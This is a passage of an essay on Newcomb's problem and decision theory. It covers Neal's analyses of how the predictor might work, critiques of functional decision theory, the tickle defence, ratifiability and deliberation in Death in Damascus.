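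Stereotypes have the opposite effect. In one of Neal's cases, the groups are equal in size, but the agent expects an average one-boxing rate of 0.46 in its own group and 0.54 in the other. It believes the prediction is right with probability 0.623 if it one-boxes and 0.751 if it two-boxes. In his most extreme case, the agent is in a group with a share of 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.769 if it one-boxes and 0.287 if it two-boxes.

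Neal counts such cases as failures of his second condition, and they would spoil a test of EDT. They matter less to an agent that only wants to know what EDT recommends, because EDT recommends taking one box whenever R1 + R2 exceeds 1.001, whether or not either figure equals R. Even in the extreme case, the figures are 0.769 and 0.287, which sum to 1.056. An EDT agent would still take one box in every case that Neal tabulates for agents ignorant of their group's habits. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the sum would have to exceed 1.1, and the agent in the extreme case would take both boxes.

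### Traits the predictor doesn't know about

An agent also has private knowledge that the predictor never used. Neal models this with a second pair of categories that only the agent considers, such as whether it has read Nozick's 1969 paper. He first assumes that the one-boxing rate for each combination of group and private trait is independent of the others.

If the predictor's groups and the private categories each contain half of the people, the agent's probability that the prediction is right is again 0.700. If the predictor's groups stay equal but the private categories contain 80% and 20% of people, an agent in the larger category should assign a probability of 0.735, and an agent in the smaller one should assign 0.562.

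The agent's choice is good evidence about how people with its own version of the trait behave. But the predictor's forecast depends on the one-boxing rate in the whole group, and people with the rare version contribute only a fifth of that. If the rare version became rare enough, the agent's choice would provide almost no evidence about the group. The agent's probability that the prediction is correct would fall toward 0.5, and an EDT agent would take both boxes.

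The independence assumption makes this effect larger than it may be in practice. It implies that the behaviour of people who have read Nozick is no evidence about the behaviour of otherwise similar people who haven't. Neal also tries a version in which the rates are related and the agent is unsure of the shares. The probability is then 0.708 if the agent expects its version of the trait to be the more common one, and 0.680 if it expects it to be the less common one. He changed both assumptions together, so these figures don't separate their effects, and he notes that he tested only fairly small departures from symmetry.

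A real agent would know thousands of such facts about itself, and nobody could do the calculation for all of them. Neal therefore doesn't claim to have shown that his second condition would hold in practice. A predictor could make the condition more likely to hold by keeping its categories secret, so that the agent couldn't tell whether the predictor had used an odd fact about it. Very narrow categories would also help, because a trait rare in the population may be common in a narrow category.

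### One prediction for everyone

In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor only estimates the share of one-boxers in the whole population. It fills the box for everyone if one-boxers are a majority and for no one if they are a minority. Each participant learns a number R and knows that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but doesn't know which.

Suppose R is 0.8, and the agent initially thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are equally likely to be the majority. If it regards itself as a typical member of the population, its own choice is a sample of one. One-boxing has a probability of 0.8 if one-boxers are the majority and 0.2 if they aren't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The agent should therefore assign a probability of 0.8 to the box being full after one-boxing, and 0.2 after two-boxing. The second condition holds, and an EDT agent takes one box because it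 expects $800,000 from one-boxing and $201,000 from two-boxing.

But the first condition fails completely. The predictor always guesses the majority choice, so it is right about everyone who makes that choice and wrong about everyone else. R1 + R2 is therefore exactly 1, as it is for any constant guess. An agent with the record would discover this. If it saw inside one earlier participant's opaque box, it would know what was in its own and would take both boxes.

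Seeing only the choices of a few earlier participants would also be enough. Each one-boxer multiplies the odds that the box is full by 4, and each two-boxer divides them by 4. Once one choice leads the other by six, the agent's own choice can change the probability of a full box by less than 0.001, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. One-boxing therefore looks better here only to an agent with very little data about other people.

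The sample of one counts as evidence only if the agent sees itself as typical. In Neal's example the population is the adults of Toronto, who might choose alike because of shared genes, the local climate or books from the same shops. The agent doesn't need to know which of these matters, or in which direction, but it must be ignorant of how the population chooses. A class of students who all know each other would therefore be a poor population. Neal suggests a group like Canadians who have bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

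Neal intends the impersonal problem as an argument for taking both boxes. Within any one population, either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. A defender of EDT can answer by averaging across many populations. If half have 80% one-boxers and half have 20%, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers belong to populations where the boxes are full. This comparison is irrelevant under CDT because an agent can't change its population by taking one box.

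### The thought "I am unusual"

An agent may accept that the predictor is 90% accurate and still suspect that it is itself an exception. Neal observes that this suspicion is easier to believe at 90% than at 99.99%. At 90%, the agent could have some trait, shared by fewer than one person in ten, that makes the predictor's success with other people irrelevant. The trait would have to be limited to about one person in ten thousand if the accuracy were 99.99%.

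A simple bound makes this more precise. Suppose that R1 and R2 both equal R, and that a fraction e of the one-boxers and the same fraction of the two-boxers share some trait. Even if all of the predictor's mistakes were about people with the trait, its accuracy for them would be at least

1 − (1 − R) / e

An EDT agent changes its decision only if the predictor's accuracy for people like it averages 0.5005 or less. This is possible only if e is at most about 2 × (1 − R), which is 20% when R is 0.9 and 0.02% when R is 0.9999.

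An agent with a rare trait should still expect an accuracy of about R unless it has some reason to think that the trait affects how people choose and that the predictor's method works badly for people with that trait. Everyone has some combination of traits that fewer than one person in 5,000 shares, so the predictor achieved its accuracy on people who were all unusual in some way.

One of Neal's numerical examples contains a group for whom the thought would be correct. The group is a tenth of the population, and 40% of its members take one box, while everyone outside it takes two. The predictor can be 94.1% accurate for both choices by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1% of the group and for nobody else. It is then wrong about 94.1% of the group's two-boxers. A member who knows all this should ignore the accuracy in the record and take both boxes, since the box is very probably full whatever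 the member does.

The thought is less convincing when it rests on a feeling of originality. In another of Neal's examples, the agent thinks of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual. It then doubts that a predictor who knows only its category would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. But other participants may also have felt original, and some may have thought of the same argument. If half the one-boxers and half the two-boxers in a record with R = 0.9 thought they were exceptions, the predictor must have been right about at least 80% of those who did. An agent with access to past participants could ask whether they had felt unusual and calculate R1 and R2 for those who had.

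If an agent already knows what a predictor forecasts for agents like it, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast, however accurate the predictor is. Suppose a philosophy student knows that Cassandra forecasts two-boxing for every philosophy student. She can learn nothing more about the box's contents from her own choice, even if Cassandra is right 99.99% of the time.

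## Working out how the predictor does it

The philosophy student could tell what was in her box because she knew the only question Cassandra had asked her. Most agents would know only that the predictor is usually right, and would have to infer its method. In a passage that Neal quotes, Shafir and Tversky give two explanations for a remarkable predictor, "excluding trickery". Either it is an excellent judge of character, working from facts such as gender, background and appearance, or it has supernatural powers. An agent facing a real predictor has no reason to exclude trickery and should consider a few other explanations too.

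### Six explanations and two tests

A predictor might use statistics on traits, as Neal's category predictor does. It might interview the agent or measure the agent's brain to find out which choice the agent is leaning towards, then forecast that choice. A more ambitious predictor might simulate the agent's whole deliberation. A dishonest one might wait for the choice and then change what is in the box. The choice might cause the earlier forecast through backward causation. Or the predictor might be guessing and have been lucky so far.

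All six could produce the same record for people who choose in the usual way. They differ more if the agent changes its mind after the prediction or decides by tossing a coin after it.

| Explanation | Agent changes its mind late | Coin tossed after the prediction decides |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on traits | Right if people with the agent's traits usually end up making the same choice | Right half the time |
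| Reading an early inclination | Wrong | Right half the time |
| Simulating the agent | Usually right | Right half the time, unless the simulation includes the coin |
| Altering the box after the choice | Right | Right |
| Backward causation | Right | Right |
| Luck | Right half the time | Right half the time |

The first test needs enough time between the prediction and the choice for the agent to change its mind. Neal mentions Slezak's 2013 suggestion that a predictor could use an EEG, since brain recordings can reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal thinks allowing so little time is ridiculous, and an agent could hardly change its mind that quickly. The test is also difficult to run on purpose, because an agent that always meant to lean toward one box and switch at the end hasn't changed its mind. A good simulation would reproduce the whole plan.

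A coin is easier to use, but it may not detect a simulation. Neal notes that a simulation of someone's thoughts would have to include the room they are in, so it might include the coin. He also describes a kind of mental coin, where the agent takes one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. Few people know whether they do until they work it out. A predictor that relied on traits or early leanings would be right about half of these choices, while a simulation would do the same sum. If the simulation is right with probability 0.99, each success multiplies the odds in favor of simulation over traits by 1.98. Five successes, each with a different phone number, multiply them by about 30.

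Nozick's rules make these tests expensive, because the Being leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomize. Neal sees no reason for this rule and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But his version probably allows each person to play only once, so the agent would need a record of other people who had tossed coins.

### Fourteen coin tosses

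Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the predictor cheating, and believes that an honest predictor cannot foresee coin flips. When the agent decides by flipping a coin, a cheat always predicts the choice correctly and an honest predictor does so half the time, so each correct prediction doubles the odds of cheating. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. After ten correct predictions they are 1,024 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%. After fourteen they are 16,384 to 9,999, or about 62%. A single wrong prediction would reduce the probability to zero, assuming that a cheat is never wrong.

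Correct predictions of ordinary choices are much weaker evidence of cheating. If an honest predictor would be right about an ordinary choice with probability 0.9, each success multiplies the odds of cheating by only 1.11, and it would take about 92 successes to match the evidence from the fourteen coins.

The coin test can't distinguish cheating from other explanations that would also let the predictor call every toss correctly. Backward causation would also have made all fourteen calls right, so if the agent began by thinking it 100,000 times less likely than cheating, it should still think so. A witness could help by looking in the box before the toss and writing down what is there, without telling anybody. This record will often disagree with what the agent finds if the predictor is altering the box after the toss, but will always agree if the forecast matches the coin in advance. Leslie's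 player, whose random choices Professor Laplace has apparently foreseen thousands of times, should at least check that nobody is swapping the notes in the box.

### What each theory does with the answer

An EDT agent needs only the probability of a full box given each choice, so it doesn't matter to EDT whether a gene or a trapdoor is responsible if both give the same probabilities. But learning the predictor's method can change those probabilities, and so can tossing a coin to decide. In one of Neal's examples, half of all participants use a device that picks one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use a device that picks one box with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart predicts 80% of people correctly. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 and knows how this works can infer that the box is full. The prediction will then be right if the device picks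 one box and wrong if it picks two.

A CDT agent asks whether anything it does now could change the contents of the box. Sjölander represents a situation as a set of equations, one for each variable, with the variable's causes on the right-hand side. To work out the effect of an act, the agent replaces the equation for the act with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Changing the choice this way doesn't affect the box's contents if a trait influences both the choice and the forecast, but it does if the predictor is cheating, because the choice then appears in the equation for the box.

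Let c be the agent's probability that the predictor alters the box after the choice. One-boxing gains $999,000 if it does and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so CDT recommends one box when

c × 999,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which means c must be above 0.001. The agent that began at 1 in 10,000 would take both boxes. After only four correct coin calls, c is about 0.0016, and the agent should take one box on its next ordinary choice, even though it still thinks cheating is very unlikely.

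Neal's case for two-boxing depends on excluding this possibility, which his rules do. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians in which a predictor is right 80% of the time. It might use church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or restaurant orders. Neal argues that a participant doesn't need to find out which it uses, because taking both boxes is better under all of these explanations. The argument is good as long as the participant is at least 99.9% sure that the explanation is of this kind.

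Backward causation would have the same effect on CDT as cheating. Nozick excluded it, but Price and Liu (2018) point out in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, CDT agrees with EDT that the agent should decline. They argue that the possibility of such unusual causal facts creates a dilemma for causal decision theorists.

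The timing of the prediction also matters to a CDT agent that can commit in advance. If the predictor will scan its brain tomorrow, a commitment today to take one box could affect the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that read the agent's DNA at birth. CDT still recommends two-boxing at any point after birth, because no commitment made then could affect the prediction.

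An FDT agent asks whether the predictor computes the agent's own decision procedure. The agent takes one box if the predictor runs a simulation, which does compute that procedure, and both boxes if it uses a table of traits, which doesn't. FDT's recommendation is less clear when the predictor reads an early inclination, since the inclination might come from part of the same procedure.

### Neal's simulation argument

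Neal argues that a predictor could never reach, say, 99.99% accuracy using statistics. Some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict those people, the predictor would need detailed data about their brains and would have to simulate their thoughts and surroundings. The number of such people is an empirical question, and if they were fewer than one in 10,000, a simpler method might be accurate enough. An agent that sees near-perfect accuracy should also remember that a trapdoor could produce it with far less technology.

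Neal then assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious and has thoughts just like the real person's. So a participant who knows that the predictor uses simulation can't tell whether they are the real person, whose box is already full or empty, or the simulated one, whose choice will determine what goes in the real box.

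Suppose the participant thinks each is equally likely, and wants the real person to get the money in either case. If the participant is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. If it is simulated, one-boxing gains the real person $1,000,000. The expected effect of one-boxing is therefore

(1/2) × (−1,000) + (1/2) × 1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT recommends taking one box, and its calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends one box, with an advantage of R × $999,000. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure, because under EDT the choice is also evidence that the other version of the participant will choose the same way.

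CDT recommends one-boxing whenever the participant's probability of being simulated is above 1/1001, so the probabilities of being real and being simulated don't have to be equal. Neal considers only participants who are sure that the predictor uses simulation, but a suspicion would be enough. For example, if a participant thinks the probability that there is a conscious simulation is just over 0.2%, and divides it evenly between being the real person and being the simulated one, one-boxing has the better expected effects.

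This makes the argument harder to resist than it first appears. One objection is that the simulation might be a zombie, with no experience at all. Neal accepts that anyone who believed this, and knew that they themselves were conscious, would know they were real. He would then treat the simulation like prediction from categories and take both boxes. But the participant would have to be more than 99% sure that simulations are zombies, unless it also doubted that the predictor was using one. (FDT doesn't depend on consciousness. A zombie that computed the same decision procedure would make the same choice.)

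A simulated participant might also not care what the real one receives. It will probably stop existing soon after it chooses either way, so it should then choose as if it were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real person and can't rule out being that person. Still, the claim that a simulated participant would care is an assumption about what people want, and functionalism doesn't imply it.

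Another difficulty is that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state exactly (the no-cloning theorem). Nobody knows whether a coarser simulation would be enough. Neal guesses that it would produce a similar conscious being, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original. A program running on an ordinary computer in an artificial environment would be much easier to predict, since the predictor could run a copy on a faster machine. Neal considers this a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether the program and its copy would be two conscious beings or one.

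Neal also concedes that simulation may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, because the participant is no longer sure that its choice comes after the predictor fills the box. If it does, he says, Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

### Several unreliable simulations

If one simulation is unreliable, the predictor could run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three simulations, in which the real participant and each simulated one independently take one box with the same probability p. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

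q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's expected payoff is

q × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

The expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it is about eight cents more than the million that the participant would get by always taking one box.

The calculation gives the same answer from the participant's point of view. There are three simulated participants and one real one, so the participant has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. It has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, but then its choice affects the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected loss and gain balance when

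(1/4) × 1,000 = (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

If every version were certain to take one box, no single simulated choice could change the majority, and a participant would do better to take both. If p fell too low, the simulations would disagree more often and one-boxing would become worthwhile again.

Eight cents is not a practical reason to randomize. Neal's point is that some arguments for one-boxing seem to wrongly treat the real and simulated participants as a single person who must always make the same choice. His calculation assumes that all four use the same probability. It also leaves out cases where the simulations disagree for reasons other than randomizing, such as one of them getting distracted.

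### A statistical cue or a computed copy

Neal and FDT both recommend taking two boxes when the predictor uses categories and one when it simulates the agent, though for different reasons. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) says he thinks this is a serious problem for FDT. He describes one predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and another that paints the $1,000 box green because that is the agent's favorite color. Neither runs anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would take both boxes. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore two-boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

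MacAskill also objects that small differences in how the money gets into the box would reverse FDT's verdict. Suppose a brain lesion makes people more likely to one-box and also, by some physical process, puts money in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that someone examines the lesion and puts the money in if it will lead the person to one-box. He presumes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, although the lesion has the same effects as before. If the physical process instead gradually became more like a predictor, at some point a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

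FDT's defenders have a good answer to the lesion example. The person examining the lesion only passes on information about it, and the agent's decision procedure has no more influence on the lesion than before. FDT should therefore recommend taking both boxes in either case.

They also reply that every decision theory has thresholds. A traveler choosing between two hotels may switch because one raises its price by a cent, and the CDT agent above switches when the probability it assigns to cheating passes 0.001. Similarly, FDT recommends one box when d is above 0.001, where d is how much more likely the box is to be full if the agent's procedure outputs one-boxing than if it outputs two-boxing. If d rises smoothly as the predictor becomes more like a copy of the agent, the two choices will be almost equally good when the recommendation changes.

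Even the Scottish case might have a d above zero. Suppose a tenth of Scots reason exactly as the agent does because they all read the same story as children. If that reasoning had led to a different choice, the rate of one-boxing among Scots would have differed by ten percentage points, which could change the forecast if the rate was already close to half. Otherwise, defenders of FDT can accept two-boxing here, as one of them, Abram Demski, suggested to MacAskill. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. He is right about the usual EDT argument, but Neal's argument does depend on whether the predictor runs one.

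It is harder to say how an agent should work out d. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false supposition. For example, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities might also be incoherent, since it would still be certain of basic arithmetic that contradicts the supposition.

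Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is at least possible. But this might not separate predictors that use cues from predictors that use copies in the same way, because a different kind of agent might also have had different genes or a different upbringing. A predictor that relied on those traits would then have made a different forecast.

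Defenders answer that CDT has a similar gap, because it also needs someone to supply the causal structure. This is fair, but statisticians have well-developed methods for learning about causes, including randomized experiments. It is much less clear what experiment would show that a forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and isn't merely correlated with it. The phone-number test provides some evidence, because a predictor that passes it without cheating must be reproducing at least part of the agent's reasoning.

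MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators are doing the same sums if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different sums otherwise. This ambiguity may not matter much to someone facing a predictor, since anyone who knows how the displays are related can work out one answer from the other. MacAskill's larger worry is that, with enough freedom of interpretation, part of the US economy might count as running the agent's procedure. Neal's argument faces a version of this problem, because functionalism also assumes there are facts about how a system works that don't depend on how someone chooses to interpret it.

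In his reply to MacAskill, Demski says that FDT was partly vague by design, and that updateless decision theory (UDT) is a clearer version of the idea. UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigned before observing anything. In single-player games, it can do this without supposing anything mathematically impossible. But the agent still needs to know how likely each forecast is under each policy. Demski also insists that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it.

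One of MacAskill's own examples shows how detailed that specification may have to be. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The predictor has put a bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to take the right one. It made its prediction by simulating the agent, and it errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb and a note from the predictor saying that it predicted "right". MacAskill says that under FDT the agent should take the left box and burn to death. A commenter replied that this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken the left box, so a real agent that sees one knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake. The real agent can then take the right box and pay the $100 without changing what the simulated agent would do.

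## What the agent's own deliberation tells it

An agent can learn something about the forecast before it chooses by noticing what it wants and which choice it is leaning toward, because the predictor may have based the forecast on the same wants and leanings. Some defenders of EDT go further and argue that an agent that pays close attention to its own mind already has all the evidence about the forecast that its choice could give it, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes, just as CDT does.

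### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The usual example has no predictor. In Ahmed's version, which Neal quotes, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Once she takes the lesion into account, smoking and cancer have no further correlation. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer. As far as Neal knows, everybody agrees she should smoke. CDT recommends smoking, but EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

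According to the tickle defence, EDT does not recommend abstaining. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, Susan can notice this desire (the "tickle") before she decides. Suppose half of all people have the desire, and 80% of them have the lesion, compared with 5% of everyone else. People with the desire smoke 90% of the time and people without it 10% of the time. Then 72.5% of smokers have the lesion, but only 12.5% of non-smokers do. Susan, who knows that she has the desire, should put her probability of having the lesion at 80% whether she smokes or not. The desire screens off her choice from the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking.

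In 1982 Eells turned this into a general argument. Let D be everything the agent believes and wants. If the common cause influences the choice only through D, and the agent knows D, then

Pr(cause given act and D) = Pr(cause given D)

and the act is no longer evidence of anything bad. According to Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, the 1982 argument also assumed that the cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, which means that the effects stop correlating once the cause is held fixed. They defend EDT without that assumption.

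In 1984 Eells extended the argument to allow for an agent's beliefs changing while it deliberates. When the agent works out which act looks best so far, it learns another fact about itself, sometimes called a metatickle, which may also be a symptom of the common cause. The agent should then recalculate with this fact included. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's conclusion that EDT gives correct advice to anyone who appropriately monitors their own deliberation.

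Other philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue that the tickle defence fails. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the defence works for some processes of deliberation, and that an adequate understanding of rational deliberation leads to those processes. Eells assumed that the agent has a full description of its own beliefs and desires, whereas Huttegger's agent arrives at one by deliberating.

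### How well the agent must know its own leaning

In Newcomb's problem everyone wants the money and knows the rules, so nothing corresponds exactly to Susan's craving. The nearest equivalent is an early leaning toward one box or two. Ahmed suggests that Shafir and Tversky's subjects thought the computer program had detected what was causing their initial inclinations. If they believed this and knew their inclinations, then according to EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal accepts this inference but sees little reason to think the subjects believed that about the program.

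Suppose a predictor reads people's leanings correctly 95% of the time and forecasts that they will follow them. Half of all people lean toward one box and half toward two, and 90% of each group do what they leaned toward. The predictor is then right with probability 0.86 about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But an agent that is certain which way it was leaning should expect a full box with probability 0.95 if it leaned toward one box and 0.05 if it leaned toward two, whatever it then does. An EDT agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.

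This result depends heavily on the agent being certain of its leaning. If it is only 99% sure that it was leaning toward one box, its choice is still some evidence about its leaning. The probability of a full box is about 0.949 if it one-boxes and 0.875 if it two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth about $73,000 more. EDT would recommend both boxes only if the agent's doubt about its leaning were below about 1 in 8,000, and it is hard to believe anyone knows their passing inclinations that well. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, 99% certainty would be enough for EDT to recommend both boxes.

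### A cause that works through the decision rule

The tickle defence also has a problem if the common cause influences which decision rule people follow, rather than what they believe or want. Nozick discussed such a case in 1969. Two people with the same craving and information might choose differently, with neither feeling a tickle beforehand, because one reasons like a causal decision theorist and the other like an evidential one.

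Ahmed considers it absurd to suppose that a lesion makes people smoke by determining whether they follow EDT or CDT. The lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard of it. EDT and CDT give the same advice to people who don't know about the lesion, so it must influence them in some other way.

Neal replies that Ahmed is right about his own case, but that in another case everybody might know about the correlation. In Neal's story, people once believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated without smoking being the cause. They all wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some smoked while others abstained. By the time researchers studied the matter, a real correlation had appeared, and a randomized trial showed that smoking wasn't causing the cancer. Smokers and non-smokers turned out to have the same beliefs and desires about smoking. The only remaining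 explanation seems to be that something affects both the decision rules people use and their risk of cancer. Neal admits that this is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual story. He also points out that Ahmed, writing about the Prisoners' Dilemma, argues that a common cause could affect how people deliberate.

Eells objected on different grounds, arguing that a rational agent's beliefs and desires determine which act it will judge correct, so a lesion could change a rational person's beliefs or desires but not their decision rule. Neal answers that this requires everyone involved to have got decision theory right, not just to be trying to. Many careful people have been wrong about Newcomb's problem for decades, whichever side is correct.

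Neal's answer is convincing about people in general, but a particular agent may have evidence about its own rule. If Susan has reasoned like a causal decision theorist for years, she already knows which rule she follows, and this knowledge screens off her choice just as the craving did. She learns something new from her choice only if she was unsure how she would reason. Likewise, if a predictor bases its forecasts on people's decision rules, somebody who has never settled on a rule can learn about the forecast by choosing, but a philosopher who has long defended one rule would learn very little.

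Neal would smoke even in his own version of the story. He imagines noticing that people who seem rational to him get cancer more often than others, and asks whether anyone would try to avoid cancer by acting in a way they considered irrational. He accepts that this is only an intuition and that a defender of EDT might choose not to smoke.

### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, whose version of EDT is the standard one, looked for a way to recommend two-boxing without bringing in causes. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that cases like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest conditional expected payoff isn't always the one to choose. Jeffrey's solution was to ask whether a choice is ratifiable, meaning it is still best assuming the agent has chosen it.

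To apply this test, the agent has to separate its final decision from the act of carrying it out. Suppose the forecast matches the decision with probability 0.9, and the act gives no further evidence about the forecast once the agent takes its decision into account. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Carries out one-boxing | Carries out two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
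| Has decided on two boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An agent that has decided on one box would do better to take two, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. An agent that has decided on two boxes has no reason to change its mind, so two-boxing is. (Some trial-and-error learners also end up with a ratifiable policy, if they settle on one at all.)

Jeffrey's test depends on the decision screening off the act. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's Prisoners' Dilemma between twins who can slip when they carry out their choices. If the twins tended to slip in the same way, what one did would be evidence about what the other did, even after each had taken their own decision into account. Cooperating could then pass the test, although it has no effect on the other twin.

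### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable choice. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, the agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted where the agent will be and is waiting there. Schwarz calls the problem unstable because neither act is ratifiable. Once the agent has decided on either city, it should expect to meet Death there and would rather be in the other.

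Suppose Death is right with probability 0.9 whichever city the agent chooses, survival is worth 1 and dying is worth 0. Let x be the agent's probability that it will go to Aleppo. Its probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo is then

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

CDT holds Death's location fixed when it compares the two acts. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.8x and staying is worth 0.1 + 0.8x. If the agent is nearly sure it will go, staying looks much better, and if it is nearly sure it will stay, going looks much better. The two are equal only when x is 0.5. If the journey costs 0.16 of the value of survival, they are equal when

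0.9 − 0.8x − 0.16 = 0.1 + 0.8x

which gives x = 0.4.

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent could ignore everything it had learned about the predictor's accuracy, but here the accuracy matters. If Death is right with probability a and the journey costs c, the two acts are equal when

x = 1/2 − c / (2(2a − 1))

If leaving Damascus reduces its utility by 0.16, an agent that thinks Death is right 90% of the time settles on a 0.4 probability of leaving, and one that thinks Death is right 60% of the time settles on 0.1. If the agent thinks Death is right 58% of the time or less, staying is at least as good as leaving, even when the agent is sure it will stay.

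EDT doesn't have this difficulty, because it doesn't use x. The agent's chance of survival is 0.1 given either choice, so the agent is indifferent if the journey is free and stays in Damascus if it isn't. *Cheating Death in Damascus* nevertheless presents problems of this type as fatal to both theories and uses them to argue for FDT.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

A CDT agent that always became certain of whichever act currently looked better would switch between Damascus and Aleppo forever. Skyrms's model of deliberation avoids this by having the agent change its mind gradually. Arntzenius adopts the same approach in *No Regrets* (2007) and calls it deliberational decision theory.

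The agent starts with a probability for each of its acts and for each state of the world. It calculates the causal expected payoff of each act and compares it with the status quo, which is the average of these payoffs weighted by the probability of each act. It then raises its probability only for acts that beat the status quo. The new probabilities for its acts are evidence about the state of the world, so it also updates its probabilities for the states, usually by holding fixed the probability of each state given each act. It repeats this until its probabilities stop changing.

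For example, suppose the journey to Aleppo is free, and on each round the agent moves x by a quarter of the difference in value between going and staying. If x starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.74, then 0.64, 0.59 and 0.55, and approaches 0.5. Arntzenius shows that such a resting point always exists when the numbers of acts and states are finite and the updating rule is continuous. If there are several, he thinks an ideally rational agent would be at the one with the highest expected payoff. He also regards the gradual process as a teaching aid, since an ideally rational agent would have had the right probabilities from the start.

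In Newcomb's problem, the same process leads a CDT agent to two-box. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to take one box or two. The opaque box then has a 50% chance of being full, so two-boxing is worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000. As the agent becomes more confident that it will take both, the chance of a full box falls toward 10%, and the two values fall toward $101,000 and $100,000. Each act loses $400,000 in value during deliberation, but the agent never has a reason to switch to one-boxing, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every stage.

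Arntzenius's title refers to the principle that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. In his version the prizes are $10 and $1, and Mary, who follows EDT, values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. Yet she knows that whatever she saw inside the opaque box, she would then value taking both at $1 more than taking one.

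CDT violates the principle in a different case, which Arntzenius takes from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worth 8.9. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be at all likely to press it, and that if he does, there is a 90% chance that he is one. Once he is sure he will press it, pressing is worth −89. Gradual deliberation stops when his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11 and his probability of pressing is 10/99, or about 0.10. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those figures pressing would still look slightly better.)

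Whether an EDT agent could have similar regrets depends on whether deliberation changes its probabilities for the states given each act. Arntzenius points out that the tickle defence relies on this kind of change. So an evidential decision theorist who uses the defence to justify two-boxing can't also assume that EDT is immune to instability.

It is less clear what an agent should do once deliberation stops. Arntzenius says deliberation ends in a "mixed decision", which is only the agent's final probabilities for its acts. His theory covers whether those probabilities are rational but not which act is rational, which he calls "odd, to say the least". He also doesn't want the agent to use a chance device to choose an act, because people rarely have one and having one would change their options.

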